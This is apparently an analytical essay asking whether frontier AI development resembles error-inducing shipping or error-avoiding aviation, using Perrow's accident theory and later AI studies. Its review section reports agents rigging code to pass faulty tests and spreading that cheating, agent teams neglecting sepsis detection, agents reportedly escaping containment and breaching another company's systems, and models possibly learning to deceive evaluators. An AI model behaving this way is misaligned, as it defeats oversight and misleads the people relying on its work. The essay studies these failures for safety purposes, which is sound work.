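# Is Frontier AI Development an Error-Inducing or an Error-Avoiding System?

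## What makes an industry error-inducing or error-avoiding?

An error-inducing system is an industry whose organisation and incentives make errors likely and defeat attempts to reduce them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow applied the term to merchant shipping. In an error-avoiding system, organisation and incentives lead people to find and remove the causes of error. Commercial aviation is the usual example. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, form a far younger industry, and it is not obvious whether it works more like shipping or aviation.

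The distinction affects what a remedy can achieve. If accidents come from immature technique or poor training, better equipment and training should reduce them. In an error-inducing industry, however, companies tend to use the same improvements to work faster or cut costs, so much of the safety gain is lost.

### Two kinds of accident

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators could have handled any one of the four failures there alone, but the failures interacted and over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow concluded that some technologies will produce such accidents however hard people try to prevent them, and he traced the danger to two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned or invisible ways. Tight coupling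 is the lack of slack, delay or substitutes that would stop a failure from spreading.

Both properties come in degrees. Even in a very complex system, most interactions are what Perrow calls linear, meaning planned and visible. Ohio University's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* suggests, as a rough guide, that a system prone to the accidents that worried Perrow might have 90% linear interactions instead of 99%.

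A system accident, or normal accident, happens when several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, in a system where they spread quickly. "Normal" here means that the design makes such accidents inevitable, not that they are frequent. In one of Perrow's examples, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis was on the Mississippi when it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The wreck cut the hull where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked through the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew then spread the oil by turning water hoses on the fire. The designers had not intended the cargo tank and the engine room to affect each other, and for several minutes nobody aboard knew that they had.

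A component failure accident follows a foreseeable path from the failure of one part, procedure or person. When a dam gives way, for example, the valley below it floods. The engineers may be unable to stop the flood, but everyone understands what is happening.

Component failure accidents are much more common than system accidents. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. According to Ohio University, Perrow estimated that about a tenth of those events were serious enough to count as accidents, and that only 5% or 10% of the accidents were system accidents. That comes to between 15 and 30 system accidents a year. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow also examined famous disasters that followed the book's first edition: the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He judged that none was truly a system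 accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes that they could have avoided.

Perrow's article offers three reasons why people in dangerous industries go on having accidents they know how to prevent. The first is production pressure, the pressure to deliver faster or more cheaply, which uses up safety margins. The second is that the people who investigate accidents often have a stake in the finding. The third is that companies can leave the public to bear the losses. All three concern organisations and their incentives rather than equipment, and Perrow's verdict on shipping rests largely on such factors.

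### Why the chart does not settle the matter

Perrow's best-known diagram, which readers often mistake for his whole argument, places industries on two axes. One runs from linear to complex interactions, and the other from loose to tight coupling. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft are complex and tightly coupled, the combination in which system accidents are most likely. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, and most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled. Marine transport is tightly coupled but mostly linear, as are dams, power grids, railways and airways (the routes and traffic control that aircraft use).

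From the chart alone, one would therefore expect flying to be at least as accident-prone as shipping. The placements are rough. Ohio University puts the airways near the centre of the diagram, and *Accidents, Normal* lists marine transport among complex, tightly coupled systems in its first sentence, but its chart puts shipping on the linear side. That first sentence also lists the air transport system, though, so the two are grouped together on either reading. Shipping's position on the chart therefore does not explain why Perrow singled it out.

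An industry's position on the chart can also change. Perrow thought air traffic control was more complex and more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes put some slack between aircraft. Organisation can also move an industry the other way, as in the wreck of the Torrey Canyon, discussed below.

### How shipping produces errors

The National Academies' *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting* summarises Perrow's argument that several features of shipping together make accidents "highly probable and almost unavoidable": economic pressure on the captain, an authoritarian order on board, the structure of the industry and of marine insurance, and the difficulty of national and international regulation. Hetherington, Flin and Mearns (2006), in *Safety in shipping*, take much the same list from the 1999 edition of Perrow's book. These factors contribute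 to accidents in different ways.

Authority is the factor closest to the accident. By tradition, a ship's captain has the last word and orders travel down the ranks. Yet nobody on a conventional bridge has all the information. The officer of the watch has the charts and most of the radio traffic, the harbour pilot knows the local waters, and the helmsman sees little beyond the heading and the rudder angle. A simple order to change engine speed may pass through three people before it reaches the engineer. A junior officer who notices a problem has to contradict a superior to report it, and the National Academies found no provision for such upward communication in the traditional arrangement. They had examined no empirical research on how much harm this does, and called it only a possible deficiency. They also noted that airline cockpit crews had had the same breakdown of teamwork. Airlines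 responded with training that encourages crew members to question one another, and some shipping companies later copied it.

Economic pressure leads to long hours and smaller crews. Hetherington and colleagues describe the chief officer of a large tanker, who must be present and awake for the 44 hours or so it takes to unload the cargo. According to the National Academies, a typical ship had a crew of 30 to 40 in the 1960s and 1970s, while modern European and Japanese vessels had 9 to 14 by about 1990, though nobody had shown whether the smaller crews caused more collisions.

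Perrow makes the sharper claim that economic pressure cancels out the gains from safety equipment. A navigation aid that would let a ship pass a narrow channel more safely also lets it pass faster or in worse weather, and the owner takes the benefit as a shorter voyage. The *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* quotes him as saying that technical fixes at sea had "simply raised production pressures". He may have put this too strongly. Hetherington and colleagues, writing two decades later, credit better ship design and navigation aids with fewer and less severe incidents, and describe the industry's safety record as fairly good. Economic pressure does offset some safety gains, but evidently not all of them.

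The shipping industry's structure determines who can object to unsafe practices. Hetherington and colleagues report that some 50,000 merchant ships trade internationally under the flags of more than 150 countries. The companies that send cargo are many and scattered, and crews have weak unions or none. Crews' position has not obviously improved. The International Transport Workers' Federation counted 3,133 crew members abandoned by shipowners in 2024, 87% more than the year before, the news outlet Context reported. They were left on board without pay or a passage home. A sailor who depends on the owner to get home will find it hard to refuse an unsafe voyage.

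Insurance can help or hurt safety. Perrow acknowledged that insurers had done much to prevent accidents, since an insurer that pays for losses has reason to insist on safe practice. That incentive weakens when the insurer spreads losses across a fleet without looking closely at each ship, because a careless owner then pays about the same premium as a careful one. It can disappear if the insurer earns its money in other ways, as Perrow found with a reinsurer that made more from currency trading than from preventing claims.

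International regulation of shipping is weak because the country whose flag a ship flies sets its rules, and owners can choose the flag. A government with stricter rules than others can therefore lose ships, which gives it a reason to relax them. American rules, for example, did not allow owners to cut crews as far as other countries did, and the National Academies counted this as a competitive disadvantage for American-flag ships.

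### The Torrey Canyon

The grounding of the Torrey Canyon in 1967, the first major oil spill, shows how a deadline in port can lead to an error at sea. The captain, whom Perrow describes as experienced and meticulous, was taking the large tanker to British Petroleum's terminal at Angle Bay in west Wales. The company's agent had told him that if he missed high water, he would have to wait five days for another tide deep enough.

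He also had to arrive early, because the crew would need about four hours in calm water to pump oil from the middle of the ship to the ends. The ship carried more oil in the middle to reduce drag in the open sea, so it drew 52 feet 4 inches at its deepest point, too much for the harbour even at high tide. Moving the oil would raise the hull by two inches.

The usual route went around the Scilly Islands, a group of 48 islets and rocks with 257 recorded wrecks between 1679 and 1933. The captain went through them instead to save about six hours. The standard pilot book called the passage "perfectly simple" in good weather, provided that the navigator checked the ship's position often. But he was running at full speed, and fishing boats kept him from making his last turn when he wanted to. Six minutes later a fresh bearing showed that he had overshot the channel. He ordered the wheel hard to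 the left, but the ship did not turn because he had left the steering on automatic. By the time he switched it to manual it was too late, and the tanker spilled about 100,000 tons of oil, which fouled some 300 kilometres of English and French coast.

Perrow notes that the wreck might have been avoided if the captain had slowed when he saw the boats, remembered the steering switch, or met no boats at all. He also admits that nobody knows why the captain made several of his choices, or whether to believe his explanations, so the case cannot prove that the tide table caused the wreck. He claims only that saving six hours put the ship close to rocks and other vessels, and that its speed left the crew no time to correct a mistake. Production pressure moved an ordinary voyage towards the complex, tightly coupled corner of the chart. Retraining the captain would not have removed that pressure, which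 came from the tides and the prospect of five idle days.

### Who writes the accident report

An industry can still learn from its accidents if somebody honestly establishes what caused them. In the United States, the Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates transport accidents, had that task at sea. Perrow relied on their reports for the first edition of his book, but later learned that he should have trusted them less.

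Leo Tasca, a graduate student of Perrow's, examined four collisions in which ships had struck stationary objects and caused very heavy damage. He compared the official findings with the court records of the lawsuits that followed. Every time, the official statement of probable cause left out the facts that would have made the shipowner liable. The injured parties brought those facts out at trial and won damages from the owner. Perrow had used one of the four accidents in his own book, fortunately with some scepticism about the official version.

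Four lawsuits are a small sample and probably an unusual one, since people who expect to lose seldom go to trial. They don't show how often marine investigators spared owners, but they do show that it happened in cases where large sums were at stake. This matters because if a report blames the officer on watch, the remedy is a better officer, and the owner's schedules, crew numbers and maintenance stay the same.

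Perrow's explanation was that shipping had too few powerful organised interests. Unions were weak, shippers were fragmented, and the Coast Guard had lost strength, so little countered the owners' influence on a finding. He suspected that the same board's aviation investigators were less biased because the interests in aviation were more evenly matched, but Tasca's four cases include no air crash that would test this. It is still the most useful idea in the contrast, because it attributes safety to a balance of power between groups, which one can look for in other industries.

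### What aviation has that shipping lacks

Airlines have a commercial reason to fear crashes that most shipowners lack, because a crash can scare away passengers, whereas ships mostly carry cargo. Perrow called air transport "uniquely favored to support safety efforts" because its profits depend on safety. Brookings (2016) adds that public faith in flying depends on people learning why a plane crashed, since someone can presumably fix a known cause. Airlines and aircraft makers still face liability, but an unexplained crash is bad for all of them.

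Airline accidents also have more influential victims, who may include legislators, executives and journalists whose colleagues will want answers. The passengers die together, in public, at a known time and place. A National Academies report on medical error observed that harm in health care comes to one patient at a time, which makes it less visible, and that it rarely affects the professional who made the mistake. Airline pilots face the same danger as their passengers, and they have strong unions. Exposure to danger seems to improve safety only when the people exposed can do something about it, since sailors are also exposed and shipping is still not safe.

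Aviation also has stronger public institutions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces safety rules for airlines, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and has no rules of its own to defend. Pilots and controllers can also report near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) confidentially to a program the regulator does not control. Perrow thought that shipping and nuclear power badly needed something similar.

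All this has produced an unusual intolerance of failure in aviation. Axios' *Why zero tolerance for airline safety lapses doesn’t extend to other industries* (2024) says that Americans generally accept thousands of preventable deaths and injuries a day, and calls aviation the "honorable exception".

Aviation is not an ideal, and Perrow did not treat it as one. In 1984 he complained that the industry had failed to improve its safety record despite its advantages. In the 1999 edition he conceded that he had misread air traffic controllers. He had asked them about safety and they had talked about safety, but a journalist who did not assume that safety was their main concern found that they judged themselves by how much traffic they could pack into an airport. Money matters in aviation, as it does in shipping. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* studied 35 large American passenger airlines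 between 1957 and 1986 and found that the less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if airlines under financial strain spend less on safety.

Aviation does not avoid error everywhere either. Perrow cites figures from the late 1990s that put Africa's accident rate at 26 times that of the United States, though airlines in both places often fly the same models of aircraft. Weather, airports and the age of fleets account for some of the gap, but a difference that large is hard to explain without considering the institutions around the aircraft too. Large scheduled airlines have become much safer since Perrow first wrote, so his early pessimism about them has not held up well, but his explanation of why they were well placed to avoid error has held up better.

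### The criteria

To apply the contrast to another industry, we also need Perrow's division of victims into four classes. First-party victims are the system's operators. Second-party victims are other staff and users, such as a ship's passengers. Third-party victims are bystanders, and fourth-party victims are future generations. From the first class to the fourth, the number of people at risk generally grows, while their compensation and their knowledge of the risk shrink.

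The contrast between shipping and aviation raises nine questions about frontier AI. Some of them require a distinction that was hardly needed for shipping, between the developer of a model and the deployer, an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work.

| Criterion | Question for frontier AI | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Do competition and deadlines use up safety margins? | Perrow |
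| Ownership and industry structure | Do those who control developers gain from caution, and is any organised group strong enough to demand it? | Perrow on industry structure; investors and corporate control are an extension |
| Authority | Can junior staff who see a problem question a decision or halt it? | Perrow, from the ship's bridge |
| Victims | Which classes of victim are harmed, and can they force a change? | Perrow's four classes; their power to force change extends his point about organised interests |
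| Visibility and attribution | Do people notice the harm, and can they establish which model, developer, deployer and decision contributed to it? | Mostly an extension; a shipwreck has a known ship |
| Reporting and investigation | Do near misses come to light, and does somebody without a stake establish the causes? | Perrow |
| Regulation | Can a public authority set rules and enforce them? | Perrow |
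| Choice of jurisdiction | Can a developer escape strict rules by operating elsewhere? | Perrow, from international regulation |
| Customers and insurers | Do buyers and insurers reward reliability? | Perrow on insurance; business customers extend his remark about fragmented shippers |

Perrow gave no weights for these features and no threshold at which an industry becomes error-inducing. He did not explain how to classify an industry with a strong regulator but powerless victims, or one with careful insurers but reckless competition. He called even his broader ranking of technologies by risk and benefit "impressionistic". We can therefore use the criteria to compare an industry loosely with two known cases, but not to score it.

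Perrow's categories apply only to accidents. He left out ordinary pollution because factories emit it in normal operation, without any accident. An article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* described this as a serious weakness, since slow damage can be as grave as a sudden disaster. The same limit would exclude any harm an AI model causes while working exactly as its developer intended.

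## What have studies of AI based on accident theory found?

Researchers have used accident theory to study AI since at least 2018, mostly focusing on a single application or the organisation that runs it. They broadly agree that AI systems can fail in ways nobody planned for, but disagree about whether AI is tightly coupled. Few examine the industry that builds the models.

### The first applications, 2018 to 2023

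Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, thought it plausible that many AI applications would be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear power or aviation. The argument is conceptual and concerns deployed applications and their operators. Machine-learning systems are opaque, so operators may be unable to tell whether a failure began in a sensor, the training data or an attack. They may also fail to recognise a near miss, because nobody knows what one would look like. AI systems that trade shares or fight may act too fast for a human supervisor to stop an error.

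Maas allowed for exceptions. Courts and other slow institutions leave time to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In health care and transport, everyone involved may care enough about safety to share lessons even with rivals. This second point resembles Perrow's explanation of why aviation is an error-avoiding system, but Maas did not develop it. He also described the proposed remedies as "largely speculative".

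High-reliability theory is more hopeful. It grew out of studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that seemed to run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarised it for AI researchers. High-reliability organisations study near misses, and treat a period without any as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They also seek out competing explanations, keep a small group aware of the whole operation, practise improvising, and let anyone halt work.

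Dietterich concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot work this way. Police in South Wales, for example, used face recognition at 15 public events, where it found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. A police force can have staff check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera in an armed confrontation has no time to check. Dietterich's advice is sensible for organisations that use AI, but it gives a company under commercial pressure no reason to follow it.

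Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, used both theories to build a scoring scheme for individual AI applications. The assessor rates coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, estimates how long operators would have to notice and correct a fault, and records which of Perrow's four classes of victim the fault could harm. They also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found malicious intent in only eight, which supports treating AI failures mainly as accidents. But two careful assessors could score the same product differently. Williams and Yampolskiy conceded that coupling is "difficult and nebulous" to classify and that the line between linear and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective", since a process that confuses a novice may look simple to an expert.

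Researchers have also disagreed about where AI as a whole belongs on Perrow's chart. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged AI complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. Five years earlier, Maas had called many AI applications tightly coupled. They disagreed partly because Maas was thinking of trading algorithms and weapons, while Bianchi and colleagues were thinking mostly of language software.

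They expected coupling to tighten as companies connected their models. They added two properties to Perrow's two: availability, because far more people can obtain a model than can build a reactor, and incompleteness, because a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy. Their essay gave examples but no test, and its description of AI is now out of date because companies run models in teams, where the models read and build on one another's work.

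### Are teams of AI agents complex and tightly coupled?

Two experiments from November 2026 provide better evidence, though neither was designed to test Perrow's theory. Both used AI agents, models that use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents that write software. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it rigged its code to pass the faulty test.

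Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then gave teams a shared file of their members' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code also cheated.

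Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. However, warnings were much less effective if they came late. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat carried no label.

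In Perrow's terms, the shared file coupled the agents tightly, because one failure spread to many agents before anything stopped it. There was also an unforeseen interaction. Vaid traced much of the early cheating to a harmless-looking sentence in the instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated before seeing any other agent do it.

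But the coupling came from the way Vaid connected the agents, and a designer can loosen it. When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's notes, an earlier accepted cheat made little difference: 39% cheated, compared with 32% when there had been no such cheat. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The result also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

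Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a failure that is harder to see. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 at $4,000 each, and that $108,000 alone exceeds the $100,000 budget for all 100 patients.

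With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two of the other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer could not have predicted these results by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

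Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, with each agent doing its own part and leaving the safety of the whole to others. To measure this, they had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Those behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender.

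Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to combine a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any part of it.

This is closer to interactive complexity, since the danger came from how the parts worked together, which often no agent had checked. But it is not quite an accident, because the researchers had made the goals incompatible, so that a program that missed more patients was also cheaper. The experiment measures which goal the agents favoured, and we don't know whether models from other developers would behave the same way.

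### Leveson's objection to Perrow

The failure of peer review in these teams fits an older criticism of Perrow by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) called his conclusion that some accidents are inevitable "overly pessimistic". Perrow had reasoned that safety devices add complexity and so create new ways to fail. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

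Dulac and colleagues accept this argument about redundancy, meaning backups and duplicate checks, but object that Perrow considered no other engineering remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. They can limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

They also consider the theory incomplete, because accidents can happen when no part has failed. The Mars Polar Lander crashed after its software mistook a false signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. We would add that Perrow's two variables are poorly specified, as the dispute over where AI belongs on his chart suggests.

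Dulac and colleagues are more critical of high-reliability theory. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, and that an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. Its crew also understands the technology almost completely. If they are right, the habits Dietterich recommended may still be worth having, but the original studies are weak evidence that those habits would work for AI, which even its developers do not fully understand.

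Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. In this view, an accident happens when a system's controls fail to enforce a constraint that must never be violated, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The analyst identifies these constraints, then maps everyone who enforces them, from operators and managers up to regulators and legislators, including the orders that pass down and the information that comes back. The analyst also checks whether each controller has an accurate picture of what they are controlling.

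Contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. One cause was the closure of a government testing laboratory. The private laboratories that took over had no duty to report contamination to the relevant ministries, so officials lost the information they needed to do their job.

STAMP suits AI better than Perrow's chart in one respect, because analysts can use it without first rating an AI system's complexity. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from the wider field of system safety. But identifying missing controls with STAMP does not by itself explain who benefits from their absence, which was a large part of Perrow's account of shipping.

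### Why organisations live with known dangers

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the system-safety approach to the organisations that develop and use AI. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They reviewed research on disasters such as Challenger, Chernobyl and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and concluded that people had known about the dangers beforehand but had not acted on them. They describe six "unlearned lessons": organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility down to operators and users.

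The bank is an example of an organization dismissing bad news. An internal stress test found that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The submarine USS Scorpion illustrates the danger of rushing. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner, and the submarine later sank.

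Kroll and colleagues see the same habits in AI. They say companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety and give safety reviewers no veto over releases, but they offer little evidence of how common this is among frontier developers. One of their best-documented AI cases is a health-care model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Because the American health system spends less on Black patients, the model underestimated their needs. The failure was serious, but it is weak evidence about the companies building the most capable models.

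Studying only disasters is also a problem, because many organisations rush and dislike bad news without having one. To know how dangerous these habits are, we would need to compare those organisations with the ones that failed. Kroll and colleagues also exclude risks from hypothetical future AI, which leaves out much of the debate about frontier models.

Kroll and colleagues find a promising counter-example in the technology industry. Large internet companies keep their services running through a practice called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and when a service has used up this "error budget", they can delay new features. Companies have their own reasons to make this commitment, because outages damage their reputations. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come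 from outside, for instance from regulation.

Bad habits can also develop in a company full of conscientious people. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes its central idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Normalisation of deviance means that people come to accept a breach of safety norms because nothing terrible has happened yet. Engineers had found erosion in the shuttle's rubber seals after earlier flights, and each safe return made it look more acceptable. By the night before the launch, those who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on those who wanted to fly.

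Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this drift, illustrate them with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and then look for them in frontier developers:

| Mechanism | Evidence they cite from AI |
|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition between developers, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Developers treat good test results and an uneventful release as evidence of safety |
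| Structural secrecy, when an organisation's divisions stop safety information from reaching decision-makers | Safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that products came first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, the published rules on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them |

They also cite a July 2026 incident in which, according to OpenAI's own report, agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into another company's systems.

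All of this evidence comes from published sources, and Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". A developer that rewrites its safety framework may be letting its standards slip, or it may have learned something. The researchers propose comparing successive versions of a framework to tell which. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while changes that follow competitive events would suggest drift. They have not yet done this. They also concede that people in AI are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but doubt that awareness is enough.

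Normalisation of deviance seems to occur almost everywhere. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found it in oil and gas, nuclear power, health care, rail and aviation. If it occurs even in aviation, finding it at an AI company would not show that the AI industry resembles shipping. We would also need to know whether anything outside the company corrects it.

A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer tried to compare the risks directly in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a personal essay from December 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Refineries rank hazards on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. The engineer roughly estimates that a well-run American refinery routinely accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source.

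The engineer took human extinction as the worst credible outcome for AI and put its likelihood at 5% to 10%, based on the median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts. The engineer argues that a mature industry that took such a figure seriously would stop work immediately.

The comparison is only as reliable as the survey, whose respondents had no record of similar events to draw on. Their answers also concern the whole field, while a refinery assesses particular hazards over one year. The engineer acknowledges this mismatch. A footnote also admits that companies try everything to avoid a shutdown, "often including motivated reasoning", so real refineries may be less principled than the argument requires.

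The essay distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones, and this distinction does not depend on the survey. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover a flat spare until an emergency. Developers sometimes catch a model trying to deceive them during a test, which makes the failure evident. If they respond by training the model to pass that test, they may only teach it to deceive them more skilfully, which hides the failure and prevents anyone from learning from it.

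The engineer also wants developers to publish their residual risk, which is the danger they believe remains after all their precautions. The engineer knew of no major developer that had done so.

### What the studies say about the industry

Perrow's verdict on shipping depended on its owners, insurers, customers, crews and regulators. Few of the studies of AI look that far.

| Work | What it examines | Attention to industry structure |
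|---|---|---|
| Maas | AI applications and their operators | Some: competition, and sectors where everyone wants safety |
| Dietterich | Organisations that use AI | None |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | A single AI application | Little: classes of victim, but not their influence |
| Bianchi and colleagues | AI as a technology | Little: a brief mention of competition |
| The engineer's essay for MIRI | The total risk from the field | Little: a comparison with the standards of older industries |
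| Kroll and colleagues | People, organisations and technology together | Some: incentives, self-regulation and the job market |
| Barkett and colleagues | Frontier developers as organisations | Some: competition and weak oversight |
| Vaid | Groups of AI agents | None |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Teams of AI agents | None |

The job market is the most encouraging item on this list. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts can choose their employer, and that some change jobs because they think a company is careless about safety. The sailors Perrow described had far less power to do this.

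Even the broader studies do not determine whether insurers charge careless developers more, whether the people harmed can force a change, or whether a developer can escape strict rules by moving. The agent experiments strengthen the case that AI systems can be complex and tightly coupled but, as with aircraft, those properties do not show how well the industry avoids error.

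## Are AI developers manufacturers, operators or both?

In aviation, one company builds an aircraft, another flies it, and a separate organisation directs the traffic. Each has reasons to check the others. An airline loses money while a faulty aircraft stands idle, so it presses the manufacturer to repair it. The manufacturer's reputation suffers when an airline neglects its aircraft, so it tells airlines how to maintain them. Air traffic controllers, who sell neither aircraft nor tickets, can hold a flight on the ground.

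These checks can fail. The manufacturer may keep important facts from pilots, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, and the division of responsibilities between organisations can be unclear. Kroll and colleagues mention a mid-air collision that raised the question of whether pilots must obey an automatic warning about nearby aircraft, or whether they or a controller may overrule it. But separation usually means that someone who would benefit from having a fault fixed finds out about it.

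AI companies divide the work of making and operating models differently, so whether the industry is error-inducing or error-avoiding depends on whom one judges. For example, a hospital can cause accidents by using a well-made model carelessly, but with enough care it can catch many of a poor model's mistakes.

### Four roles, often in one company

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says governments should hold four groups to security standards: developers, inference providers (which host and run models), deployers and users. These groups correspond only roughly to the roles in aviation.

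| Activity | Who does it | Nearest role in aviation | Main control over safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Developer | Aircraft manufacturer | Chooses the training and the tests, and decides whether to release the model |
| Serving it, so that customers can reach it over the internet | Inference provider, often the developer itself | Partly the airline | Sees requests, blocks customers, replaces or withdraws the model |
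| Building a product on it, or putting it to work in a business | Deployer | Airline | Chooses the model's instructions, tools and permissions |
| Using it | Employee or member of the public | Flight crew or passenger | Sets the task and may check the result |

Air traffic control has no obvious counterpart in AI development. Nobody monitors the agents of rival developers as they work and keeps them from interfering with each other.

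Developers that keep their models' parameters private usually serve the models themselves, sometimes alongside cloud companies, which makes them both manufacturers and operators. They may also build and sell products that use the models, such as chatbots or coding tools. They can monitor how people use a model, change it overnight, and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus can't refit every aircraft overnight, so in this respect frontier developers are better placed to correct their errors.

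The same arrangement lets a bad change spread just as quickly. Kroll and colleagues describe a faulty update to a popular security program that crashed a large fraction of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets. A developer that updates its model overnight could likewise give every customer the same new fault. Deployers who tested the old version would have to test the new one, unless the developer lets them keep using the old one for a while.

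AI developers that serve their own models also face less outside checking than aircraft manufacturers. An airline keeps its own maintenance records and has reasons to complain about an aircraft. When a developer serves its own model, it holds most of the evidence about how the model behaves across customers, and each deployer sees only a small part. The developer has exceptional power to find and remove errors, but that doesn't mean it has a strong enough reason to use that power.

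### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer has released the parameters, it can't monitor, change or recall the copies people have downloaded. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it. If the developer also runs the model as a service, it can monitor, change or withdraw that service, but not the downloaded copies.

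A developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded, just as an aircraft manufacturer can't take back the aircraft it has sold. But the manufacturer knows which airlines bought its aircraft, and a regulator can ground them all. Nobody keeps a comparable register of downloaded models. The developer therefore has to take its precautions before release, in training, in testing and in deciding whether to publish. After release, it will learn about failures only if someone reports them or they become public.

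Open release restores some of the separation between manufacturer and operator that aviation has. A deployer can keep a version it has tested without worrying that the developer will alter it, and outside researchers can examine the model without asking permission. This helps careful deployers, but it does nothing to restrain anyone who deploys the model carelessly or removes its safeguards on purpose.

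### When the developer is its own customer

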